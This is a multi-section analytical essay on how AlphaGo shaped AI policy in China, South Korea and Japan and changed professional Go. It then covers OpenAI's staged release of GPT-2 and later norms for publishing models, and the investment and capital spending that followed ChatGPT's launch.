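The plan had a clearer effect on the United States than AlphaGo had on the plan. When the plan came out, Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) linked it directly to the Go defeats. The article carried by CNAS a few weeks later reversed the Sputnik story, presenting AlphaGo, an American-owned program, as a wake-up call for China. In 2019, Newsweek wrote that after Ke's loss the AI race was on.

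American worry predated the plan. Creemers and colleagues, writing less than two weeks after its release, mention an existing debate in Washington over whether to tighten reviews of Chinese investment in Silicon Valley AI companies. The plan added a date and an explicit goal, so anyone who wanted to argue that China meant to dominate AI could now cite a document from its own cabinet. Creemers thought at the time that it was a mistake to see the plan as merely a bid for world domination, because the Chinese leadership was mostly concerned with domestic problems such as the cost of health care for an ageing population.

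Ding tried to measure how close the AI race between China and the United States was. He estimated each country's share of world capacity in four areas (hardware, data, research and the commercial AI sector) and combined them into an index from 0 to 100. China scored 17 and the United States 33. China led only in data, which would have needed more than four times the weight of each other area to make the scores equal. Ding offered the index as a first rough estimate, since reliable figures for both countries were scarce. Still, it gave little support to the idea that China was winning, an idea he listed among the myths about Chinese AI.

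People can act on the expectation of a race even if it rests on poor estimates, because each side has to prepare for what the other might do. If Ding's suggestion is right, Chinese officials drew on the Obama administration's AI reports for a national plan, which Americans then took as proof of a Chinese challenge. AlphaGo played a small part in this. It mainly gave the American debate a vivid opening story, which made a long planning process look like a sudden response to a Western victory.

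### South Korea's trillion won

The South Korean government published an AI strategy on 17 March 2016, two days after Lee's last game against AlphaGo, and promised 1 trillion won (about $860 million) by 2020. *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem* (McFaul, Chahal and colleagues, 2023) reports that the package included a research centre with participants including Samsung, LG Electronics, Naver and Hyundai Motor. President Park Geun-hye credited the "AlphaGo shock" with teaching the country the importance of AI before it was too late.

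Korean officials had earlier work to draw on, so they didn't have to design a five-year research programme in two days. In December 2015 a state electronics institute had given the president's science advisers a study on making the country more competitive in AI, *인공지능 분야 국가경쟁력 제고 및 사업화 혁신 방안* (오, 2015). The science ministry had started a larger project, Exobrain, in May 2013. According to Science Times' *사람과 의사소통하는 인공지능 컴퓨터 개발 착수* (2013), it was to cost 107 billion won over ten years, 80 billion of it from the state, and its first goal was software that could compete with people in a quiz. IBM's Watson had won a televised quiz in the United States in 2011, so AlphaGo wasn't the first foreign demonstration to serve as a benchmark for Korean AI policy.

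Another influence was the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", the theme of the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2016. On the day of Lee's last game, ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent* discussed AlphaGo and Davos together as it described the government's plans for an AI task force and new institutes. The Japanese science agency JST later also attributed the phrase's importance in Korean policy to AlphaGo and Davos. This looks like the policy window that John Kingdon described, in which a dramatic event helps people who already have a proposal. The match probably explains why the government announced so much so quickly, but it explains much less about what the strategy contained.

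The sum was also smaller than it looked. Mark Zastrow's *South Korea trumpets $860-million AI fund after AlphaGo 'shock'* (*Nature*, March 2016) reported that the trillion won included 138.8 billion already budgeted for that year, which left 861.2 billion for the next four years. Spread evenly, that is 215.3 billion a year, 55 per cent more than in 2016.

Even 55 per cent overstates what the match changed, because the budget would have grown without it. *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, by 이, a researcher at KISTEP, the state institute that helps plan research spending, projected the existing programmes forward to 2020. It started from a slightly lower figure of 135.2 billion won for 2016 and reached a total of 744.1 billion for the five years. The pledge of a trillion won therefore added only about 260 billion, and the state could have expected to spend the other three-quarters, roughly, anyway.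 For 2017–2020, the pledge was around 40 per cent above the projected path, a real increase but a modest one for a national shock.

Most of the existing money did not go to the kind of research behind AlphaGo either. By 이's count, brain science received 47.6 billion won of the 2016 total and machine learning 2.9 billion, or about 2 per cent. Experts he surveyed ranked machine learning as the most important core technology, and he recommended spending the extra money on it. In August 2016 the government announced a further AI project worth 768 billion won, though it is unclear how much of this overlapped with the trillion won. By then ministries and companies were competing hard for funds, and some relabelled existing projects as AI. Comparing the number of AI projects before and after the match would therefore overstate how much new research began.

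In 2017 an economist at Hanyang University told the South China Morning Post that investing in AI had become a popular government catchphrase after the match, and that officials had paid little attention to it before. A computing professor at KAIST, a leading technical university, thought that the technology itself had changed little, but that government, business and the media had at least begun to see its importance. LG Electronics opened an AI laboratory in June 2017, and the messaging company Kakao teamed up with Hyundai. As in China, though, private investment had started to grow before the match. McFaul and colleagues find that investment in Korean AI companies rose in almost every year from 2014.

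### After Park's removal

Parliament impeached Park in December 2016 over a corruption scandal, and the Constitutional Court removed her in March 2017. The change of government tested whether her AI programme would outlast her, because her successor, Moon Jae-in, came from the rival party and had no reason to protect her projects for their own sake.

The research institute survived Park's removal but did not become the national centre that the government had described. Private companies were to found it, and the state would then pay for its core research projects, according to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*. It opened in October 2016 as the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, or AIRI. Two years after Park's removal it still had a prominent director, the computer scientist Kim Jin-hyung, who gives his title as its head in a 2019 presentation, 김 (2019),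 in *인공지능 시대에 대응하는 소프트웨어정책연구소의 역할*. The ministry had once called the institute a "pivot" for the whole country's AI research, but a business directory, BounceWatch's *인공지능연구원 (AIRI)*, now lists it as a start-up with 14 employees that works on financial AI and conversational characters. The number may be wrong, since such directories are often out of date.

The policy did much better than the institute. Moon's government published a national AI strategy in 2019. The Government of South Korea's *Korea National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reproduces a speech in which Moon referred to AlphaGo's victory over Lee as perhaps only the beginning of AI. The Digital New Deal followed in 2020, redirecting state funds towards AI and promising a "data dam", a large government store of data for companies to train their systems on. *Korea National AI Strategy* (2023), from the state research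 institute KISDI, counts new AI policies in every year since 2016. Moon's conservative successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, kept the goal of making the country third in the world.

Private investment was less steady. McFaul and colleagues estimated that Korean AI companies received $2.76 billion in investment in 2021. In 2023, The Asia Business Daily's *Future Food AI... 70% Have Not Received External Investment* reported a decline since 2020 and described start-ups that had lost all outside funding. The two accounts differ on when the downturn began, but together they show that the enthusiasm of 2016 didn't guarantee start-ups funding seven years later.

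The nearest thing to an attempted reversal in public spending came in 2024, when Yoon's government cut the whole research budget by 9.4 per cent, to 26.5 trillion won. The budget then rose by 11.5 per cent in 2025, with a further 19.3 per cent planned for 2026, according to ministry figures in University of Seoul's *2026년도 R&D 예산 규모 및 전략* (2025). This is good evidence that cuts to Korean research spending are hard to sustain, but weaker evidence about AI, because the cut applied to research in general and Yoon continued to prioritise AI.

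AI spending has since grown far larger. Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* (2026) reports that the draft budget for 2027 gives 4.1 trillion won to AI within the state's strategic research programmes, 69 per cent more than in 2026. The science ministry's AI budget, which covers more than research, is 9.4 trillion won, or 57 per cent of the government's planned AI spending. If the 2016 programmes had kept growing at about 5 per cent a year, as 이 projected, they would have totalled about 240 billion won in 2027. The categories have changed too much for an exact comparison, but changes in definition could not explain a gap this large.

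By Robert Higgs's standard for government spending, this spending is far above its old path. But the steepest increases came a decade after the match, and the government now gives reasons other than the match for them. The national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) cites the country's need for growth and the AI plans that the United States and China issued in July 2025 in the summary of its action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). Some earlier problems have returned with the increased spending. BizHankook's *Government-led AI Bubble* reports that ministries are competing over the same initiatives and that 14 projects did not undergo the usual feasibility studies.

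The timing links AlphaGo to South Korea's programme more clearly than to China's. About a quarter of the trillion won was new money, and later presidents from both parties renewed the commitment. We can't tell whether it would have lasted because of AlphaGo alone, since the later budgets had newer and stronger reasons behind them.

### Japan, without a defeat

Japan is a useful comparison because it also has a long tradition of professional Go, but neither match took place there or involved a Japanese champion. Its government still acted in the same spring, setting up an AI Technology Strategy Council of ministries, universities and industry in April 2016, according to Cabinet Office documents. The council had until the end of the fiscal year to produce research goals and a roadmap for industry. The stated aim was to win the global competition of the Fourth Industrial Revolution by combining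 AI with Japanese strengths such as robotics.

The Seoul match could have sped up the creation of Japan's council, since Japanese officials had the same news as everyone else. But the language is that of Davos, and Japan created its new AI body within about a month of the match even though no Japanese champion had lost. This makes it more likely that South Korea would also have had some kind of AI strategy in 2016 if Lee had won. Japan's response meets the test of timing, but it is doubtful whether the change was new, and the council is too ordinary an administrative body to be much evidence about permanence.

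### Professional Go

Among Go professionals, the change was deeper and has lasted. Lee retired in 2019. In an interview with The New York Times five years later, summarised by The Decoder, he said that losing to AI meant, in a sense, that his "entire world" had collapsed. He had thought of Go as an art and an extension of his character, and he saw no point in competing for second place behind a machine. In October 2026 he appeared at a press conference in Seoul for the television series *Unemployed Lee Se-dol*, in which he tries jobs that AI can't yet do, such as washing the windows of tall buildings and delivering yogurt drinks. *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo* (Lee Yoon-seo, 2026) also lists university lectures, board game design and a Netflix competition among the things he has done since retiring.

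Most of his colleagues kept playing but changed how they studied. Professionals now check their games with programs stronger than any human, and they routinely play openings their teachers would have called mistakes, such as an early invasion of the corner. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a Go program to assess more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The moves improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared, and players made more moves nobody had tried before.

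This change does well on all four tests. It began soon after the matches, and earlier programs had been too weak to teach professionals anything comparable. It has continued for years after the public lost interest in Go. Any player can go back to studying without a computer, but will probably lose more games. The change also differs from a social norm in Cristina Bicchieri's sense, because a professional would want to train with a superhuman program even if no rival did, and perhaps more so, since the advantage would be greater.

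Lee's defeat convinced professionals that they had something to learn from a machine, but they could make one part of their daily training only because DeepMind published its method and other people released a program that used it. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, and withdrew it from competition after Wuzhen. Players could learn from its published games, but to check their own moves they needed a program they could run themselves. Volunteers began building one, Leela Zero, in late 2017, using the method in a paper that DeepMind had published that October, and made it free for anyone to use.

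## Did the staged release of GPT-2 change how AI researchers publish?

OpenAI released GPT-2 in increasingly large versions over nine months in 2019. This started a serious argument among AI researchers about what they should withhold, and a few other laboratories copied the method, but it soon fell out of use. Companies still keep models' weights to themselves and let customers use the models online through an interface, but they had strong commercial reasons to do that anyway.

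### Four versions in nine months

Before GPT-2, machine-learning researchers expected one another to share their advances so that others could check and build on them. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019) credits early leaders of the field with creating this norm deliberately. OpenAI departed from it on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs in many styles. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would not release the trained model because of concerns about malicious uses, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. It called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure. OpenAI did publish a paper, some samples and a much smaller version of the model.

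OpenAI had no timetable at first. It switched to what it called a staged release only in May, when it published a second version, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The versions differed in their number of parameters, or weights. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says the aim was to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

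| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

Researchers at Cornell University produced the scores by asking people how credible they found text from the three larger versions. In an earlier Cornell study, 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from The New York Times. A person had generated samples and chosen among them, as someone running a disinformation campaign would, so the study measured what a person could do with GPT-2's help rather than the credibility of its typical output.

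Other partners looked for specific harms. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on text from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and got it to write propaganda for them. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but considered that rate too low for the detector to be used alone. Suppose the detector also wrongly flags 5 per cent of human writing, and 10 of every 1,000 articles are synthetic. It would then flag about 10 synthetic articles and 50 human ones, so about five of every six flagged articles would have been written by people.

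In August, OpenAI concluded that coordination between laboratories was difficult but possible, that synthetic text could convince people, and that such text was hard to detect. Coordination was difficult partly because OpenAI often didn't know whom to contact at other organisations about unpublished work.

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far but accepted that it could not know of every threat. Other developers had released larger models since August, but OpenAI completed its plan to give the field an example of a full staged release. It also noted that the full model's output was only slightly more credible than that of the half-size one. Comparing a model only with the one before is a reasonable way to judge a single step, but it is risky as a general rule because a developer can reach almost any level of capability through steps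 that each look harmless.

### Did withholding the model buy time?

OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped that withholding the model would limit how many organisations did so at first, and give the field time to discuss the implications. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model.

One attempt became famous because its author changed his mind. Connor Leahy, a student, spent about 200 hours copying GPT-2 with free computing from Google, and announced that he would publish his version on 1 July. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as deliberate defiance of OpenAI's strategy. Leahy published a long defence of his plan and invited objections. OpenAI staff talked to him for an hour without persuading him, but he gave up the plan after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research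 Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Leahy still stood by most of his arguments, but he now thought that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed to establish a norm of respecting each other's safety concerns before then.

This looks very much like a norm in Cristina Bicchieri's sense, or an attempt to start one. Leahy would have preferred to publish his copy of GPT-2, but he held back because of how publishing would affect what researchers could expect of each other. But his copy was weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had released, so he gave up little by withholding it and didn't keep anything dangerous from the public.

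Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published a full-size copy of GPT-2 in August. Neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, and Google supplied computing for the project. They argued that many others could do the same, and that defenders needed large models because these were the best tools for detecting synthetic text. Their copy performed about as well as the original on most of the datasets they tested.

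Withholding GPT-2 therefore kept a full-size version from the public for about six months. OpenAI withheld its own version for more than two months after that, but this can't have done much to stop anyone who could download the students' copy.

Gokaslan and Cohen also had help from a similar model, Grover. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had followed OpenAI's example and withheld Grover's largest versions, but the students could still adapt its code and reuse most of its training settings. Withholding a model achieves less if other developers publish what is needed to copy it. The cost of copying also falls quickly. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) pointed to a program by Andrej Karpathy that could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20.

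### Publicity and technical detail

GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, provides better evidence about what other developers need to catch up. OpenAI published a paper on the 175-billion-parameter model in May 2020 but did not release the weights. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, traces how GPT-3 and eight similar models spread. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication. The first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, took about two years.

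The main obstacle was computing power, followed by engineering expertise. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first among the things that made development easier or more likely, ahead of donated computing power and open-source tools for training large models.

Publicity mattered most to developers such as Google and DeepMind, which already had the engineers, data and computers. By Cottier's account, they lacked the knowledge that such models would be so useful and would improve so predictably with size. His best guess is that the existence proof brought their efforts forward by six months, with a 90 per cent range of one to 18 months.

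Published details helped smaller groups more. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, saved about a month on its own model by using GPT-3's published training settings, but lost about two months because nobody had published suitable training code. Cottier estimated that publishing all the settings for a model like GPT-3 saves someone copying it about 8 per cent of the computing cost.

Excitement about GPT-3 rose most after people with access began posting its output on Twitter, rather than when the paper came out. That fits the idea that a demonstration can influence people whom a paper has not. However, Cottier couldn't separate the effect of this excitement from the effects of the paper or inside knowledge. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told him that colleagues had begun scaling up language models soon after October 2019, and that GPT-3 added an "organizational push". Cottier also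 warned that he was generalising from a few cases and that many of his estimates were very uncertain.

If GPT-2 spread in the same way, OpenAI withheld the wrong thing for slowing its strongest competitors. It publicized the result and kept back the weights, which those competitors could produce themselves. Delaying the announcement might have worked better. Cottier estimates that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by nine, partly to postpone wide access to such models. He thinks both delays significantly slowed the spread of similar models, though he did not estimate by how much. But OpenAI said in 2019 that it was worried about spammers and propagandists, and withholding the weights made more sense against people who couldn't train their own model.

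### Prudent precedent or publicity stunt?

According to CSET, many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was courting the media and making its results harder to check, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to develop norms for risky research, even if GPT-2 itself wasn't especially risky.

The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for releasing the model but didn't claim to know whether OpenAI should have done so. Hugh Zhang was firmer in his essay for The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies, such as chemical weapons, but that deceptive ones, such as photo editing, lose most of their power once everyone knows about them. In his example, Stalin could erase rivals from photographs because few people knew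 that photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop, which is widely known, has done relatively little harm. Zhang wanted people to know as much as possible about what GPT-2 could do, and feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI and end the open culture that had helped the field grow.

Zhang's argument works better for fake news than for spam, which is a nuisance because of its volume even if nobody believes it. He also doubted that GPT-2 was clearly better than models already in the open, and thought OpenAI had picked flattering samples. He later corrected his post because he had linked to the wrong set of raw samples, and the right ones were closer in quality to those OpenAI had featured. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* took the other side. It reported that GPT-2 predicted text from Wikipedia articles slightly better than the previous record-holder,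 which had been trained on that same collection, although some of the test data overlapped with GPT-2's own training data.

The better argument for OpenAI's staged release was that it could help the field handle later models. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good in this case because the work was so easy to replicate, but she thought it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the intention but doubted that it needed "all the fanfare".

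It is unclear from the record whether OpenAI wanted the fanfare. But if Cottier is right about publicity, fanfare makes it harder for a developer to slow others down, whatever its motive. The critics were closer to the truth about how dangerous GPT-2 was. Clark has since become more cautious about acting on forecasts. In 2024, in remarks quoted by Willison (2024), he called policy "a ratchet" and warned against using imagined future risks to justify policy in the present, because governments rarely give up powers once they have them.

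### Impact statements and publication advice

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a section on its broader impact, both good and bad. The rule applied to more than 9,000 submissions, according to *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020). Reviewers could flag ethical concerns, and the organisers passed flagged papers with strong technical reviews to a group of ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that the advisers received 13 papers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that their authors rewrite the impact section or remove problematic data.

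The separate section lasted one year. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) recounts that the next organisers surveyed authors and replaced the section with a question about negative impacts in a checklist on responsible research. Meanwhile, the idea was spreading to other conferences and journals, though *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) found that authors had too little guidance on what to write or why.

The checklist is still in use. The version in *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026) warns that the organisers will reject any paper without one before review. Authors must still report whether they discussed possible harms, but they no longer have to discuss them, and they may generally answer "No" without being rejected for it. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical methods, answers "No" and explains that it mentions benefits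 but doesn't address any negative impacts. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) complains that NeurIPS has buried the subject in a "long and tedious checklist" that doesn't reach readers. NeurIPS does publish the completed checklist with each paper, but after the references, where few people are likely to look.

GPT-2's influence on the 2020 NeurIPS rule requiring impact statements is uncertain. The organisers justified the rule by the field's growing impact on society, and other research communities had already used such statements. The timing is weak evidence that the GPT-2 debate caused the rule, which came a year later.

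The link to the Partnership on AI is much clearer. Soon after the GPT-2 announcement, this non-profit held a dinner with OpenAI, one of its members, to discuss publication. The two then began a joint project on the questions researchers should ask before publishing, and in 2021 the Partnership advised developers to be careful about sharing software that might do harm. The advice was voluntary, and by then the most important decisions were no longer about what to put in a paper.

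### Access through an interface

In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 to approved customers through an API, which lets other software send text to a model on the company's computers and receive its reply. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) contrasted this with the year before, when the company had withheld its text generator for fear of misuse. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights: selling access would help pay for its research, most organisations couldn't afford to run such large models themselves, and the company could respond to misuse more easily. It reviewed each application before launch and could cut off customers who broke its rules.

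*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) made a general case for this approach. A model's weights are information that people can copy, but they also work as a tool, which a developer can let people use without giving them the weights. Shevlane argued that withholding only some of the information works poorly, because users tend to end up with either too little to use the system at all or enough to use it for anything. For example, Microsoft researchers published the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users either got no text from it or found substitute code online and had the whole system. Controlling access also lets a developer close a user's account later, whereas it can't take back information it has shared.

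Releasing models through an interface has sometimes worked as a safeguard. OpenAI (2024) described how it and Microsoft disrupted state-backed hackers who were using OpenAI's models, which would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the weights on their own machines. But the safeguard depends on keeping the weights secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022, and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

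This practice has lasted better than the others that followed GPT-2, and OpenAI and Anthropic still sold their leading models this way in 2026.

### Staged release and open weights

In 2019 several developers followed OpenAI in holding back their larger models. The Allen Institute and the University of Washington did so with Grover, and the software company Hugging Face did so with a conversational system based on GPT-2. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, and noted that this matched the public versions of Grover and GPT-2.

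The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* argues that staged release did not catch on after GPT-2, and that companies instead tested their models for dangers, added safeguards and released them, until Anthropic brought back withholding with Claude Mythos Preview. This is true of releasing a model in increasing sizes. But OpenAI staged GPT-3's release by audience, opening it to a small group first and planning to "broaden access over time".

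Researchers and companies kept developing that version of the idea. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors wouldn't fear losing it if they reported unflattering results. In 2024 OpenAI suggested that a developer with a severely dangerous model might warn the operators of critical infrastructure and limit access while they prepared. It compared this to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until there is a fix. Anthropic used much the same reasoning in 2026 when it chose the first users of Mythos Preview, although it chose them itself rather than leaving the decision to a neutral board.

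Open weights never disappeared. By late 2022, anyone could download BLOOM, a GPT-3-sized model from an international research project, and Meta was giving the weights of OPT-175B to researchers it approved. Zhang's fear that openness would end was therefore too pessimistic for the field as a whole, though OpenAI did stop publishing the weights of its main language models.

OpenAI changed course in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong open models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted in January that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open-sourcing. An executive at the data company Databricks told Fortune that value was moving from models to the products businesses build on them, and that open weights would let OpenAI reach customers who didn't want to use ChatGPT or its API. OpenAI released two open-weight language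 models that August, ending a closed policy that had lasted about five years, until a competitor made it a commercial disadvantage.

### Would companies have done this anyway?

AI companies would probably have begun offering models through interfaces at about the same time without the argument over GPT-2, though they might have said less about safety. OpenAI put revenue first among its reasons for selling access to GPT-3, and software companies had been moving their products online for years. A company that spends millions of dollars training a model also has an obvious reason not to give it away. In 2022, Cottier predicted that the leading developers would become more secretive and listed four incentives: keeping a technical lead, protecting commercial secrets, avoiding regulation and reducing the risks from misuse. Only the last has much to do with the argument over GPT-2.

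In 2019, the Allen Institute, a non-profit, and Leahy, a student, both withheld work with OpenAI's example in mind. This is the clearest evidence of GPT-2's influence, because neither had much to gain by withholding anything. Practices that relied on such restraint mostly weakened or ended within a few years, while access through an interface, which also brought in revenue, became standard.

Commercial motives explain the withholding of Mythos Preview less easily, since Anthropic gave up general sales of its strongest model, but withholding a model can also be good advertising. The Decoder quotes Willison as saying that "too dangerous to release" is a great way to create excitement about a new model, though he expected that the caution was justified this time. Anthropic could point to working attacks on real software, whereas OpenAI in 2019 mainly had samples of text and a forecast.

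## What did the launch of ChatGPT do to investment?

Investors revalued companies within two weeks of ChatGPT's launch, and venture capitalists moved money into similar systems within a year. The largest technology companies took longer to raise their spending, and had already been planning to spend more on AI. By 2026 they and their customers had signed contracts and taken on debts that would be very expensive to get out of.

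### A low-key launch

Little about ChatGPT was technically new. According to its launch post (OpenAI, 2022), OpenAI built the chatbot from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. It used the same methods as for its earlier system InstructGPT, but collected the data slightly differently. People wrote sample conversations for the model to imitate, then ranked alternative replies. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to score replies, and trained the chatbot to earn higher scores. Paying customers could already use similar models through OpenAI's API, but ChatGPT was free.

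According to a press account that Willison (2023) quotes, some OpenAI staff bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

In December 2022 The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over the threat ChatGPT posed to its search business. Google already knew that such a chatbot was possible, because it had announced its own, LaMDA, in 2021, though it had never opened it fully to the public. It learned from ChatGPT's launch that the public wanted a chatbot and that a competitor was willing to supply one. Google announced its response, Bard, in February 2023. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day.

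On 23 January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, which press reports put at $10 billion. The negotiations had begun before ChatGPT's launch: The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2022, more than a month earlier, that the two companies were in advanced talks about more funding. ChatGPT's success may still have made the deal larger or quicker.

### Share prices after the launch

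By the middle of 2023, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had gained 150 per cent since ChatGPT's launch and shares in Meta 142 per cent, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *They're Calling It the AI Bull Market*. On their own, these gains are weak evidence of the launch's effect, because other things were also happening in the market. Meta was recovering from a long slump. On the day ChatGPT came out, the head of the US central bank, Jerome Powell, signalled that interest rates would soon rise more slowly, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose about 3 per cent.

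Economists use event studies to separate the effect of one piece of news from everything else that moves share prices. They first use data from before the event to estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market. The abnormal return of company i on day t is then

AR(i, t) = R(i, t) − [α(i) + β(i) · R(m, t)],

where R(i, t) is the company's actual return, R(m, t) is the market's return, and α(i) and β(i) describe the normal relationship. If α is 0 and β is 1.5, a share should rise by 3 per cent on a day when the market rises by 2 per cent. If it rises by 5 per cent, the abnormal return is 2 per cent. This works best if the news surprises everyone at a known moment and nothing else affects the company at the same time. ChatGPT became famous over several days, so researchers need a longer window, which also lets in more unrelated news.

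Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, dealt with part of this problem by comparing companies. They estimated how much of each company's work could be helped or taken over by generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. They analysed 19,265 job tasks, of which 14 per cent were directly exposed, according to Mirova's summary, also titled *Generative AI and Firm Values*. Programmers, for example, are much more exposed than health-care workers. The economists then considered a portfolio that holds shares in the most exposed fifth of companies and bets against the least exposed fifth. When the whole market rises, the gain on one side of this portfolio roughly cancels the loss on the other.

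*AI and Finance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) reports that the portfolio would have earned 0.44 per cent a day in the two weeks after the launch. Over ten trading days that compounds to about 4.5 per cent, close to the 5 per cent in the 2023 version of the paper. The effect was stronger for companies with more data. It also persisted after controls for industry, company characteristics and the usual market factors, according to slides by Whelan, who discussed the paper at a conference. Those controls matter because companies with many office workers may also be more sensitive to interest rates, which were also in the news that fortnight.

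This is good evidence that investors' expectations changed soon after the launch, but it only measures how some companies did relative to others. If the launch had raised the value of every company equally, the portfolio would have earned nothing. The result is also about companies that might save on labour by using AI, so we can infer little from it about how much anyone would spend on building AI.

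A ban in Italy let researchers test the effect of removing ChatGPT on a small scale. The country's data protection authority had it taken offline there for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, and Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that the more exposed Italian companies did worse during the ban. *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024) covers this research and several other event studies, including one by Pietrzak that found investors barely reacted when companies simply mentioned ChatGPT in their regulatory filings.

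Later launches also affected share prices. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 releases by five developers and found that the shares most sensitive to AI did better than the least sensitive ones in the days around the releases. This makes it harder to say how long the effect of ChatGPT lasted, since investors kept getting new reasons for optimism.

### Venture capital and capital spending

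The table shows the combined annual capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, in billions of dollars, based on their accounts. Capital spending is what companies pay for long-lived assets such as buildings and computers. The last column shows the yearly change in private investment in AI companies. The 2025 figure in that column comes from the data company Crunchbase, and the rest come from successive editions of Stanford's *AI Index*.

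| Year | Four companies | Without Amazon | Private AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 69 | 52 | +6% |
| 2020 | 95 | 55 | +9% |
| 2021 | 128 | 66 | More than doubled |
| 2022 | 151 | 87 | −27% |
| 2023 | 147 | 94 | −7% |
| 2024 | 228 | 145 | +45% |
| 2025 | 376 | 244 | About +75% |
| 2026 | 720–740 (planned) | 500–520 (planned) | No full-year figure yet |

The figures for planned 2026 spending come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which also counts some leased equipment. By that definition, the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024 rather than $228 billion, so the change in method accounts for only a small part of the jump.

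Private investment in AI fell in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT, but investment in generative AI rose from about $3 billion in 2022 to $25 billion. Interest rates were high, and global venture funding across all sectors dropped by 38 per cent that year, by Crunchbase's count. ChatGPT therefore seems to have first redirected money towards generative AI, and it probably also kept the total for AI from falling further. The boom in total AI investment came later. According to Crunchbase, AI start-ups raised about $114 billion in 2024, $202 billion in 2025 and some $240 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone, most of that last sum in four giant deals.

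Capital spending by the four companies also fell slightly in 2023. The fall was due to Amazon, which had built many warehouses during the pandemic and then cut back. Without Amazon, the total grew by only about 8 per cent. The mix of the companies' purchases changed much faster than the total. Nvidia's sales to data centres, including the four companies' own, rose from $15 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $47.5 billion in the next.

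Robert Higgs's method of extending the old trend gives an idea of when capital spending left its earlier path. From 2019 to 2022, spending by the three companies other than Amazon grew by about 19 per cent a year. At that rate it would have reached $124 billion in 2024 and $147 billion in 2025. Actual spending was 17 and 66 per cent higher. With Amazon included, the earlier growth rate is 30 per cent and the trend for 2024 is $255 billion, which is more than the companies spent, so the break does not appear until 2025. Planned spending for 2026 is far above both trends, so both baselines show a break, though at different dates.

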